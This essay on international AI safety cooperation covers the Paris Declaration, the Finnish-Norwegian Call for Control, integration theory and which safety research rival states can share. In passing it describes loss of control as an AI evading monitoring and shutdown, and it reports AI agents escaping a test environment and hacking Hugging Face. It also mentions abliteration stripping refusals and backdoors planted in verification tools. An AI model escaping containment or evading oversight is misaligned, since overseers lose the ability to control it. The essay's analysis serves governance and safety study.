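# Whether international technical cooperation on AI safety can proceed while control and authority stay unresolved

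## What is agreed and what is left open

International cooperation on AI safety is work that governments, companies and researchers do together across borders to find out what advanced AI systems can do and to limit the harm they might cause. Much of it is technical. Governments test models jointly, compare test methods and plan how to warn each other when something goes wrong. They do this without having agreed who may set binding rules for AI, who would make decisions about systems that several states run together, or who may cut off anyone else's access. The Paris Declaration, which a handful of states and about ten AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, illustrates the limits of agreement.

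### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might check whether a model will help plan a cyberattack and, if it refuses, whether it still refuses after an hour of coaxing. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or France's INESIA.

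Arguments about "who controls AI" tend to run together three separate things.

*Sovereignty* is a state's right to make and enforce rules on its own territory without a higher authority over it. If an international body could forbid a company in California to release a model until outside testers had examined it, the United States would have given up some sovereignty, even if it agreed with the rule.

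*Authority over a shared system* is the recognised right to decide how several parties use, change or close something they run together. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a group of European and Canadian institutes for states to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent for advanced AI. If states did so, somebody would have to decide which models to train on the shared computers, who may use the results, and when to switch a model off. Each state's right to rule its own territory doesn't settle these matters.

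*Control* is the practical ability of a state or company to run, alter, stop or deny access to a system, whether or not it has the right to. An American company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers could cut off a Norwegian ministry in an afternoon. Norway is fully sovereign and could ban the model, but it couldn't restore the ministry's access. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) pairs "sovereign AI capacity" with reducing strategic dependence on technology from elsewhere. It uses the language of sovereignty, but the worry about dependence is mostly about control.

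*Loss of control* is a different problem, in which an AI system acts outside what any human can direct or stop. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), a Japanese news report, distinguishes it from misuse. In a cyberattack a person uses AI as a tool, whereas in a loss of control the AI evades monitoring and shutdown mechanisms and people find it extremely hard to regain control. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the American company OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. That episode is better read as a warning of loss of control than as a full case of it. Loss of control and disputes between states over control can each occur without the other. For example, two states can quarrel over control of a system that obeys its owner perfectly.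 Diplomats use "control" for both problems, so readers need to check which one a text with that word in its title is about.

### Four ways to leave a question open

Deferral means starting joint work while leaving a question of sovereignty, authority or control undecided. It comes in four forms.

- *Silence.* The parties write nothing about the question and begin. This is the quickest form, and each government can go home with its own reading of the text.
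- *A reservation clause.* The parties write down that joint work neither strengthens nor weakens anyone's claim. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contains the best-known example, which let states with rival claims to the same ice do science there without conceding anything. An AI version might provide that a state which lets a foreign institute test a model does not thereby accept the institute's right to license it.
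- *Division of authority between the parties.* Each party decides about its own part, so that nobody has to decide about the whole. The partners in the International Space Station each keep jurisdiction over the modules they register.
- *An interim rule.* The parties adopt a temporary way of deciding and use it until they agree on a permanent one. Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, ran on interim agreements until 1973.

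The forms have different effects once someone needs a decision. If the agreement is silent, the parties have no procedure and must invent one during the dispute. A reservation clause protects every party's legal position but decides nothing. Division works as long as the matter can be divided. Only an interim rule provides an answer for the whole matter, and some parties will like that answer more than others will.

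### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

French president Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that, according to the French presidency, they included heads of state and government, the US Treasury secretary, UN and OECD officials, researchers, and company chiefs including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The meeting ended with a declaration that some governments call the Paris Call.

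The published lists of the declaration's signatories differ, and six states is the safe count. The text that the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Canada's list, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives by name, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The shorter list is right about Japan. According to Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his government had decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage. ASCII also reports that Japan stayed out. The UK government's *PM call with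 President Macron of France* (2026) says that the prime minister joined the call and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise, but does not mention a signature. The Dutch list was probably copied from an attendance list, since its nine names are exactly France plus the eight countries whose leaders, by the French presidency's count, took part in the meeting.

The company signatories are easier to establish. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, and Canada's adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil-society groups. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore signed commitments that their government did not, though its Treasury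 secretary took part in the meeting.

The signatories begin by stating that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. They agree that a clear and predictable regulatory framework is needed, that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, and that rigorous evaluation standards are necessary. Verification means checking that another party has done what it said, without relying on its word. The commitments that follow do not mention verification.

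Those commitments come under three headings. The quickest way to understand them is to look at the verbs. Signatories "commit" or "agree" to some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

Under the first heading, policy makers, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, tools and methods. The signatories want to focus particularly on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. They also recognise a role for NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which safety institutes already compare methods. Their firmest technical promise is to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard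 format and to create a shared repository that the public can use.

Even here, some questions remain undecided. Nobody has defined "non-sensitive", and one government could treat a finding about how a model helps with a cyberattack as a public warning while another treats it as a secret. Nor did the signatories name a host for the repository, a date for opening it, or a procedure for removing an entry that one party wants gone. These are questions of authority over a small shared system. The repository "could" hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests, but its contents are not settled either.

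The second heading covers responsibility, where the signatories leave the most to individual states. They commit to strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those same authorities and with credible independent evaluation. No common body writes the standards or judges compliance, so states keep their authority. This is simple enough for a French company in France, but the signatories did not explain which national authority is the competent one if two disagree about a model that an American company builds at home and sells in thirty countries. How much the commitment demands also depends on how strict each country's standards are.

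Under the Declaration, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting tests by qualified independent evaluators, but only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with existing practices and arrangements. In effect, this leaves control in the strict sense with whoever holds the weights, because the company still decides how much access a tester gets.

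Developers also commit to building mechanisms that can shut a model down during training, during internal use and after release. This commitment covers only operations "within their control". Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't stop the copies that other people run on their own machines. The signatories acknowledge the related danger of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's trained refusals by editing its weights. They agree that it is important to address this danger while preserving the benefits of open publication, but they don't commit to any particular remedy.

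The text is weaker on liability than reports of it suggest. ABC Color, following the French presidency's account, reported that policy makers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. In the text, they only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to do so, which a state could do for years without adopting any.

The third heading is information sharing and early warning. Signatories commit to this in general terms. On specifics, they recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents among governments, among companies, or between the two. They also see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". This is the clearest postponement in the Declaration, because it leaves open whether the mechanism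 will exist as well as what powers it would have. Alongside it, policy makers make a firm but purely domestic commitment to offer secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

The Declaration has no reservation clause. The closest it comes to an interim rule is its reference to existing practices, which in effect keeps present arrangements running while the signatories work on new ones. It is not legally binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had no objection to anything in the statement, but that without regulators to follow up it "will never work". He was talking about its prospects with companies. It is unclear whether the same is true between governments, because states often keep promises that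 no court can enforce but also often break them.

### Three positions on authority

The Paris signatories list *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) among their foundations, though it went further than they did. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched it at the United Nations on 21 September 2026, with 22 initial signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission. The signatories want AI to "remain under human direction, oversight and control", so "control" in the title refers mainly to preventing loss of control over AI, but the means they propose also bear on sovereignty.

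They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to look into founding an international institution that could write standards, make verification possible, and convene governments once AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. According to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

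The case for such a body is that most power to regulate is national, even though the risks cross borders. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave that reason for signing. His foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, later went further than the Call by suggesting a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the climate convention. The Call itself is only a request to explore. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency, thresholds or mandatory testing regime. Its signatories have said they are willing to discuss an international authority, but they haven't accepted one yet.

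Five of the six undisputed Paris signatories had also signed the Call. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, France had not signed it, and neither had the United States, China, Britain, Japan or India. The Call had proposed mandatory testing and an institution. The text signed in Paris seven weeks later instead supported evaluation where appropriate and described a mechanism that might help.

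The United States rejects the institution outright. On 22 September, the day after the launch, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country opposes any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (The Irish Times, *A global scheme for AI*). On 19 November, ten days after Paris, Trump said at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" to stifle it (ABP Live, *APEC Summit*).

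The slogan rests on at least three reasons, which have different implications. The first is the claim that regulation hinders innovation. G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September adopted a milder version of this when they agreed to limit new rules to gaps that existing frameworks can't fill, according to Jiji Press' *ＡＩ開発規制を抑制＝Ｇ２０イノベーション相会議*. The second is a dislike of new bureaucracy. The third is competition. Asked about deeper cooperation with China, Trump answered, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot."

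The first two reasons are objections to authority and would leave room for purely technical work. The third would not, since shared research could narrow the lead even without a global regulator. American conduct in the autumn of 2026 fits both readings. Washington agreed with Beijing on a hotline for high-risk AI incidents, but it turned down a French plan for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about risks, which is technical work among allies. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), relaying Politico Europe, gives a French and an American account of the refusal. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that Washington wanted to follow its own approach and asked the others to wait for its assessment. An unnamed White House official called the plan vaguely defined and worried about needless bureaucracy.

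China signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration, but it supports international governance of AI as long as it takes place through the United Nations. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to align their strategies and technical standards and to form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". AFP's *AIサミット声明、「国家安全保障」に非対応として英は署名せず* reports that China also signed the statement of an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

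The framework Fu described is "consensus-based", which gives each large state a veto, so China can support it without accepting a rule-maker above itself. The institution that Stubb and Støre have in mind would verify what states and companies do, and a veto would matter most there. Fu did not say whether China would admit inspectors. He attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, referring to Pax Silica, an American-led effort to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China. He also insisted that every country should be free to choose its own AI systems.

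## The argument for starting with technical work

Governments that can't agree on an international authority for AI still test models together. Many supporters of this work expect it to produce useful results now and to make the political questions easier to answer later. Their argument has five premises.

1. States can share some safety work without giving up control.
2. That work yields results that matter.
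3. States can set open claims aside, divide them or cover them with an interim rule while shared facilities run.
4. Governments and companies will pay for the work without knowing who will finally be in charge.
5. The results make a later settlement easier and do not replace it.

A government that only wants better tests does not need premise 5, but one that expects joint testing to lead to agreed rules needs all five. If each premise were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

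The argument is much older than AI, and Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a detailed version of it for AI. It divides AI governance into four jobs (building scientific understanding, setting standards, spreading the benefits and protecting collective security) and expects many overlapping bodies to do them, with none holding authority over the rest. It argues that treaties on many AI issues are out of reach for now, so progress has to start with non-binding agreements that international organisations gradually absorb. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) similarly recommends developing solutions in small settings and using the big summits to scale them up later.

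### Mitrany's agencies

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political economist, published *A Working Peace System* in London in 1943. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) places him among the many writers who were prompted by the war to design a new world order. Mitrany thought it was a mistake to start with a constitution for a league or a federation, as many did, because this would force states to argue about sovereignty before they had any experience of working together.

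In his alternative, which became known as functionalism, governments pick a need that none of them can meet alone, such as running a railway network across several countries. They set up an agency with only the powers its task requires. People come to rely on the service, so a government that withdraws suffers politically at home. Governments then set up more agencies for other needs. Each agency takes over a little authority, and over time this adds up to a good deal of international government, without any state having to vote on giving up its sovereignty as a whole.

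Mitrany postponed the general question of sovereignty, but his agencies had real powers over their own tasks, such as running a railway. A network of safety institutes that compares methods but makes no decisions has much less power. His theory therefore supports starting with small tasks more than it supports starting without anyone in charge.

### Ernst Haas and spillover

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the American political scientist Ernst Haas asked what pushes cooperation from one field into the next. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six states had created a common market for the two industries. He described two kinds of pressure, which he and his followers called spillover.

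One pressure comes from the work itself. A common market in coal works badly if each country's railways charge more for carrying foreign coal. So the six governments had to either extend common rules to freight rates or lose part of what they had joined for. The other pressure comes from people. Once officials in Luxembourg were making decisions about steel, the steel companies and trade unions began to lobby there. They formed associations across borders, came to expect answers from the new centre, and asked it to do more. Haas thought political integration happened when enough people had shifted their expectations in this way.

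The same thing could happen in AI. Suppose ten safety institutes agree on a test of whether a model will help with cyberattacks. Companies would then want to take the test once and have all ten countries accept the result. Somebody would have to rule on disputed results, and the ten governments would end up discussing a common authority that none of them had planned. When Kratsios warned against a "drift" toward global governance, he was describing spillover as a danger. Premise 5 therefore gives some governments a reason to join technical work and others a reason to avoid it. Norway might join because the work could lead to an institution, and the United States might stay away for the same reason.

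The European record supports this argument less than it first appears to. The Coal and Steel Community had a High Authority that could bind companies and governments from the beginning, so cooperation spread from a narrow field in which the states had already settled who decides. Integration also stalled in 1965, when Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from meetings of the Council of Ministers. The compromise that ended the crisis in 1966 in practice let a government block a majority vote when it considered very important interests to be at stake. Haas later conceded that he had underestimated what a leader like de Gaulle could do.

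### Communities of experts

Peter Haas (Ernst's son) and Emanuel Adler proposed a mechanism that doesn't need an agency. In a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, they and others wrote about "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share beliefs about how a problem works, what counts as evidence and what policy should aim for.

The process starts when officials face a problem they don't understand. They may not know what their country's interest in it is, so they ask specialists. If specialists in different countries agree, their governments get much the same advice. Some specialists take posts in ministries and continue to advise from there. Governments then revise their aims, and a deal becomes easier to reach because those aims are now compatible.

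Peter Haas's main case was the clean-up of the Mediterranean from the 1970s, which involved governments otherwise hostile to each other. He found that countries adopted stronger pollution controls where marine scientists had established themselves in government. Adler traced how American strategists developed the idea of nuclear arms control and brought it to Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

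This theory currently fits AI best, because experts can persuade officials even when no one has settled who is in charge. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that voluntary exchanges between experts have already built some consensus across national differences, for example on the importance of red lines. It cites the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from countries including China and the United States. This is evidence that scientists agree, but the theory also requires governments to change their aims in response.

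Common needs do not always lead governments to cooperate. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, includes the criticism that he put too much faith in common needs and so ended up suggesting that experts could resolve political conflicts by debate. Expertise did not resolve such conflicts during COVID-19. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, governments disputed where the disease came from and treated expertise as partisan, and a shared interest in ending the pandemic was not enough to bring them together.

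### Politics inside the technical work

One objection to Premise 1, that states can share some safety work while keeping control, is that technical questions already contain political ones. For example, a team testing whether a model gives dangerous help in biology must choose whom to compare the model's users with (such as novices with a search engine or trained virologists), how much extra help counts as dangerous, and how many false alarms to tolerate. Each choice can move a model from "safe" to "unsafe", which costs somebody money.

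The best reply is that measuring what a model can do is separate from deciding whether to permit it. Two governments can agree that a model raised novices' success at some task from 10% to 25%, and one can then ban the model while the other allows it. They still have to agree on what to measure, which is also a political choice, but a much smaller one than what to permit. The word "some" in Premise 1 also means that a few clear cases are enough to support it.

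"Obstinate or Obsolete?", a 1966 essay by the Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, challenges premise 2. Hoffmann argued that economic integration would not spread to what he called high politics, meaning security, diplomacy and a nation's standing in the world. A government will accept a loss on farm prices if it expects to win something back on steel. But it won't gamble this way with its survival, and it would rather rely on its own uncertain means than on a shared process that might go against it. If he was right, states will share only trivial AI work and keep to themselves whatever they care about.

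Defenders of integration can answer that the boundary moves. Few things were closer to the core of a state than its currency, yet eleven European countries adopted a common one in 1999. But that was more than thirty years after Hoffmann's essay, and AI policy probably doesn't have that long. A better answer is that work can be important without being sensitive. If researchers discover that a widely used test gives unreliable scores, every government that relies on the test should want to know, and the discovery gives nobody a weapon. Premises 1 and 2 both depend on how much work of this kind there is.

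Mitrany's own theory poses a problem for premise 3, on running shared facilities while claims stay open. He expected whoever did the work to gain authority. If he was right, the state that hosts a shared laboratory and employs its staff will slowly acquire a claim to run it, whatever the founding document says. A rival that foresees this has a reason to insist on settling authority at the start. Premise 3 is also in some tension with premise 5. If joint work leaves every claim unchanged, it's not obvious why it should make a settlement easier.

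The two premises are compatible if the work changes what the parties know and want but not their legal claims. Two neighbours who dispute the ownership of a well can test the water together without giving up their claims. If the water is poisoned, both have much less reason to fight over the well.

### Relative gains

Premise 4 requires governments to pay while final control is unresolved. They might refuse for fear of hold-up, where a partner uses its control of a joint project to demand better terms once the others have spent their money. They could also have reason to refuse even if every partner keeps its word.

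Ernst Haas believed that West European governments had largely stopped arguing over how to divide the pie and were looking instead for "the means for increasing the overall size of the pastry". Joseph Grieco quotes this phrase in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) in order to disagree. Grieco is a realist, so he starts from the fact that states have no higher power to protect them. The Open University's introductory course *China and the USA* explains that realists therefore expect a state may turn down a deal it would gain from if its rival would gain more, because the rival could one day use the difference against it. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* adds that extra wealth can become military power, since a state can spend it on weapons as well as on schools.

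Grieco expressed this idea as U = V − k(W − V), where U is a state's utility, V is what it gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much it minds falling behind. k is near zero between close friends and large between bitter rivals.

Suppose states A and B could build a joint testing laboratory. A already has good testers and would gain 3, while B has few and would gain 5. The numbers are invented, and k is 2 for state A.

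| | A's gain | B's gain | Value to A when k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint laboratory | 3 | 5 | 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1 |
| Joint laboratory, and B pays A 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 − 2 × (4 − 4) = 4 |

Both states would gain from the laboratory, but A refuses because its payoff from joining is −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by refusing. A would refuse at any k above 1.5. Trump's reluctance to integrate with China while America leads reflects the reasoning of a state with a high k.

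One reply to Grieco, in the bottom row, is that the partner who gains more can compensate the other. This works for money and computing time, but less well for knowledge, since nobody can tell in advance what it will be worth. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* is a debate between Grieco, Powell and Snidal about when the fear of falling behind prevents cooperation. Duncan Snidal had argued that this fear fades as the number of states grows. If ten states could join the laboratory and A stays out, A falls behind nine others instead of one. But frontier AI is mostly a contest between two countries, where Snidal's point helps least. Robert Powell had argued that relative gains matter when a rival could profitably turn them into force. This is more encouraging for safety work, because k then depends on the subject. A warning that a certain kind of agent tends to escape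 its test environment gives a rival little to attack with, whereas a method for making agents more reliable might give it a lot.

Open University also describes the extreme case in which states care only about their relative position. Every deal is then zero-sum, however large the joint benefit. Few governments behave this way all the time, as trade between the United States and China shows.

### Cover for inaction

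Critics of premise 5 suspect that technical work does replace a settlement, because reports and meetings let governments look busy. Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate*, a 2026 opinion piece, makes this charge using the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Global emissions have risen by more than half since the panel published its first assessment in 1990. The United Nations has now set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue for AI, and the writer expects them to achieve as little.

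The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, another opinion piece, describes a case closer to AI. A UN group of government experts on cybersecurity first met in 2004 and agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015. The next round of talks deadlocked, and the process split into Russian-backed and American-backed tracks. The permanent UN mechanism that followed still has no binding rules.

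Neither case shows that expert work caused the delay. Emissions might have risen faster without the climate panel, and the cyber group was negotiating norms rather than running tests together. But the two cases do show that agreement on facts doesn't guarantee agreement on rules. The best example in favor of starting with technical work comes from Wilkinson and colleagues. An American-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of coolants, was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. When they became willing in 2016, they could move quickly because the text already existed.

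### Authority first

People who think authority must come first can accept that joint testing is useful and still think it can't achieve the main goal. Testers without a right of access see only what a company or state chooses to show them, so they will learn least about whoever has most to hide. States can also agree on a fair rule most easily while nobody knows who will win, and every year of technical work under the present arrangements gives the current leaders more to protect. The Call for Control leans toward this view.

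The columnist in The Indian Express comes close to this view. He or she proposes binding national law wherever frontier laboratories operate, mandatory cross-border incident reporting, and the use of computing-power monitoring to inspect the most capable systems. The columnist also argues that a decade-long consensus process can't keep up with a technology that changes every few months, which is probably the strongest argument against building trust slowly.

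Getting the leaders to agree is difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and whose penalties no state could veto. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Støre's model for AI, came eleven years later, well after the arms race had begun, and started with limited inspections. Most states accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

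A group of willing states could found an AI authority without the United States or China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) treats the Call as a possible sign that middle powers are building the networks they would need. Such an authority could set conditions for selling models in its members' markets, but it couldn't stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous one. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain should use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and concludes that this requires the United States and China to take part.

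### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, doubt that either approach will produce binding rules soon. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Rapid progress may therefore become feasible only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore, which they expect will take a crisis.

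A visible disaster creates a political opening. It concentrates attention, shortens the time for objections and lets a few officials act without the usual vetoes until interest fades. Lasting rules are most likely if nobody can deny the problem, if it hurts all the major powers equally, and if it strikes a field with respected experts and existing ways to coordinate. The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions, and governments responded with the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks. COVID-19 killed millions but led to few lasting international rules or institutions.

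COVID-19 is an awkward case for the argument for starting with technical work as well. The World Health Organization had experts and monitoring in place long before 2020 and still couldn't coordinate the response. Wilkinson and colleagues blame its lack of enforcement powers and its earlier weakening, which fits the argument for settling authority first.

Their advice is nonetheless close to the five premises. They want governments to draft modular treaties in calm times and leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty for a later approval phase. This is still deferral, but premise 5 comes true only after a shock, when the earlier work makes a settlement easier. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents was a small test of the idea. Within four months governments had produced the Call, an American-Chinese agreement on an incident hotline and the Paris Declaration, none of which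 created a binding regulator. By the Chatham House criteria, that outcome was always unlikely, because the attack did not hurt the major powers equally. Relying on a shock is also risky, because a loss of control might be too severe to learn from, and a government that blames its rival for a disaster may cooperate less afterwards.

### What would count as evidence

1. *States can share some work and keep control.* Repeated joint tests between rivals would support this, provided that neither side later finds it has helped the other build stronger systems. It would count against the premise if governments kept classifying the methods or if testers could get nowhere without the weights.

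2. *The results matter.* The thing to look for is a changed decision, such as a company fixing a safeguard because a joint test exposed a flaw that national testers had missed. The number of meetings and reports tells us almost nothing.

3. *Shared facilities can run while claims stay open.* A facility has to survive a serious dispute about who decides before it counts for much. Calm years are weak evidence, and so is a facility that lasts by avoiding every contested decision.

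4. *Parties will pay without knowing who will be in charge.* Multi-year budgets for things that lose their value if a partner leaves would be good evidence. Spending on what each state would have built at home anyway would not. Refusals need careful reading, since Washington's rejection of the French plan for a G7 testing group counts against this premise if fear for its lead was the reason, but much less if the White House's stated objections were the real ones.

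5. *The results help a later settlement and do not replace it.* The clearest support would be a treaty or common rule whose negotiators took a definition, threshold or procedure from earlier joint work. Governments that repeatedly cite continuing research as their reason to postpone a decision would be evidence against it. If a settlement follows a disaster, it will be hard to tell how much the earlier work contributed, and the best clue will be whether negotiators used what the experts had prepared or started again from nothing.

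## Which safety research rival states can share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental detonation could have led to a war that neither side wanted, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and sorts AI safety research by how risky it would be for rivals to do it together. Premise 1 is that states can share some safety work without giving up control. It holds if some AI research, like those devices, makes a rival's systems less dangerous to everyone and can be shared without revealing related secrets.

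Scientists already share a good deal of safety research, though governments have been more cautious. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

### The risks of sharing

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of joint safety research. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help a rival catch up with the leader. It could expose secrets from outside AI, since two states that study how AI might attack their computer networks may have to tell each other where those networks are weak. Finally, it could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides will use.

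A discovery that helps both states equally leaves the gap between them unchanged but gives both more dangerous AI, so a cautious government might not want the research done at all. If the discovery mostly helps the state that is behind, the state that is ahead faces the relative-gains problem that Grieco described.

The paper's 22 authors based their analysis on game theory, past cases and their knowledge of the field. They did not count how often earlier joint projects had leaked secrets or strengthened a rival. They also did not assess the benefits of cooperation, so an area they rate as low-risk could also be low-value. None of them listed a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so the paper is a better guide to concerns in Oxford and Washington than to those in Beijing.

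### Four kinds of work compared

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" compares four areas and rates verification methods and shared protocols as less difficult for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

*Verification methods* are ways to check a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Sharing these methods does little to advance a rival's capabilities, because a check only confirms or refutes a claim already made. Confirming how many chips ran for how many days doesn't teach anyone to build a better model. The parties can also agree in advance to limit a check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

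In verification, unlike the other areas, cooperation also helps each state trust the results. A state has little reason to believe readings from a device its rival built alone. If they build it together, as American and Soviet scientists did with methods for measuring nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, both know how it works. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its security, or one side could hide a backdoor in the device to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

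*Protocols* are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of the facts an incident report should contain. Writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The danger is political, because states and companies use standards bodies to favour their own products. For example, Chinese participants have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union that China could then require foreign companies to follow. Bucknall and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions.

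*Infrastructure*, meaning shared computers and software for safety research, is riskier because it has so many uses. A cluster of chips that can run large safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and a partner with access can tamper with the cluster. Sharing general-purpose testing software, like the *Inspect* toolkit that Britain's safety institute publishes, gives away much less.

*Evaluations* can be riskier to share than they seem. To find out the worst a model can do, a tester must get it to perform at its best, and the techniques for that also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products. A good test of skill in cyberattacks also gives anyone who wants an AI attacker a target to train towards. Tests for false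 or biased answers raise few of these problems.

Governments have not followed this ranking. The Paris signatories made commitments on evaluations but none on verification. That makes some sense among allies, who fear each other less. It would be a poor model for work between the United States and China, unless they could test models without revealing much to each other.

### The Singapore priorities

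A month after Bucknall and colleagues finished their paper, more than 100 participants from 11 countries had met in Singapore and were revising a shared list of priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several safety institutes, all of whom took part as individuals. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

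They also marked some research as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that developers would gain from sharing it even with competitors. They cite Bucknall and colleagues for this idea, but Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both documents, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

Some of the priorities carry little risk by the Bucknall criteria. Thresholds for unacceptable risk are a kind of protocol, and better measurement, which would let two laboratories get the same result when they test the same model, exposes few secrets. Research on dangerous capabilities is mixed, and the contributors sensibly separate warnings from methods. A state may well want to warn others that a new system could help criminals everywhere, but it may not want to share methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model.

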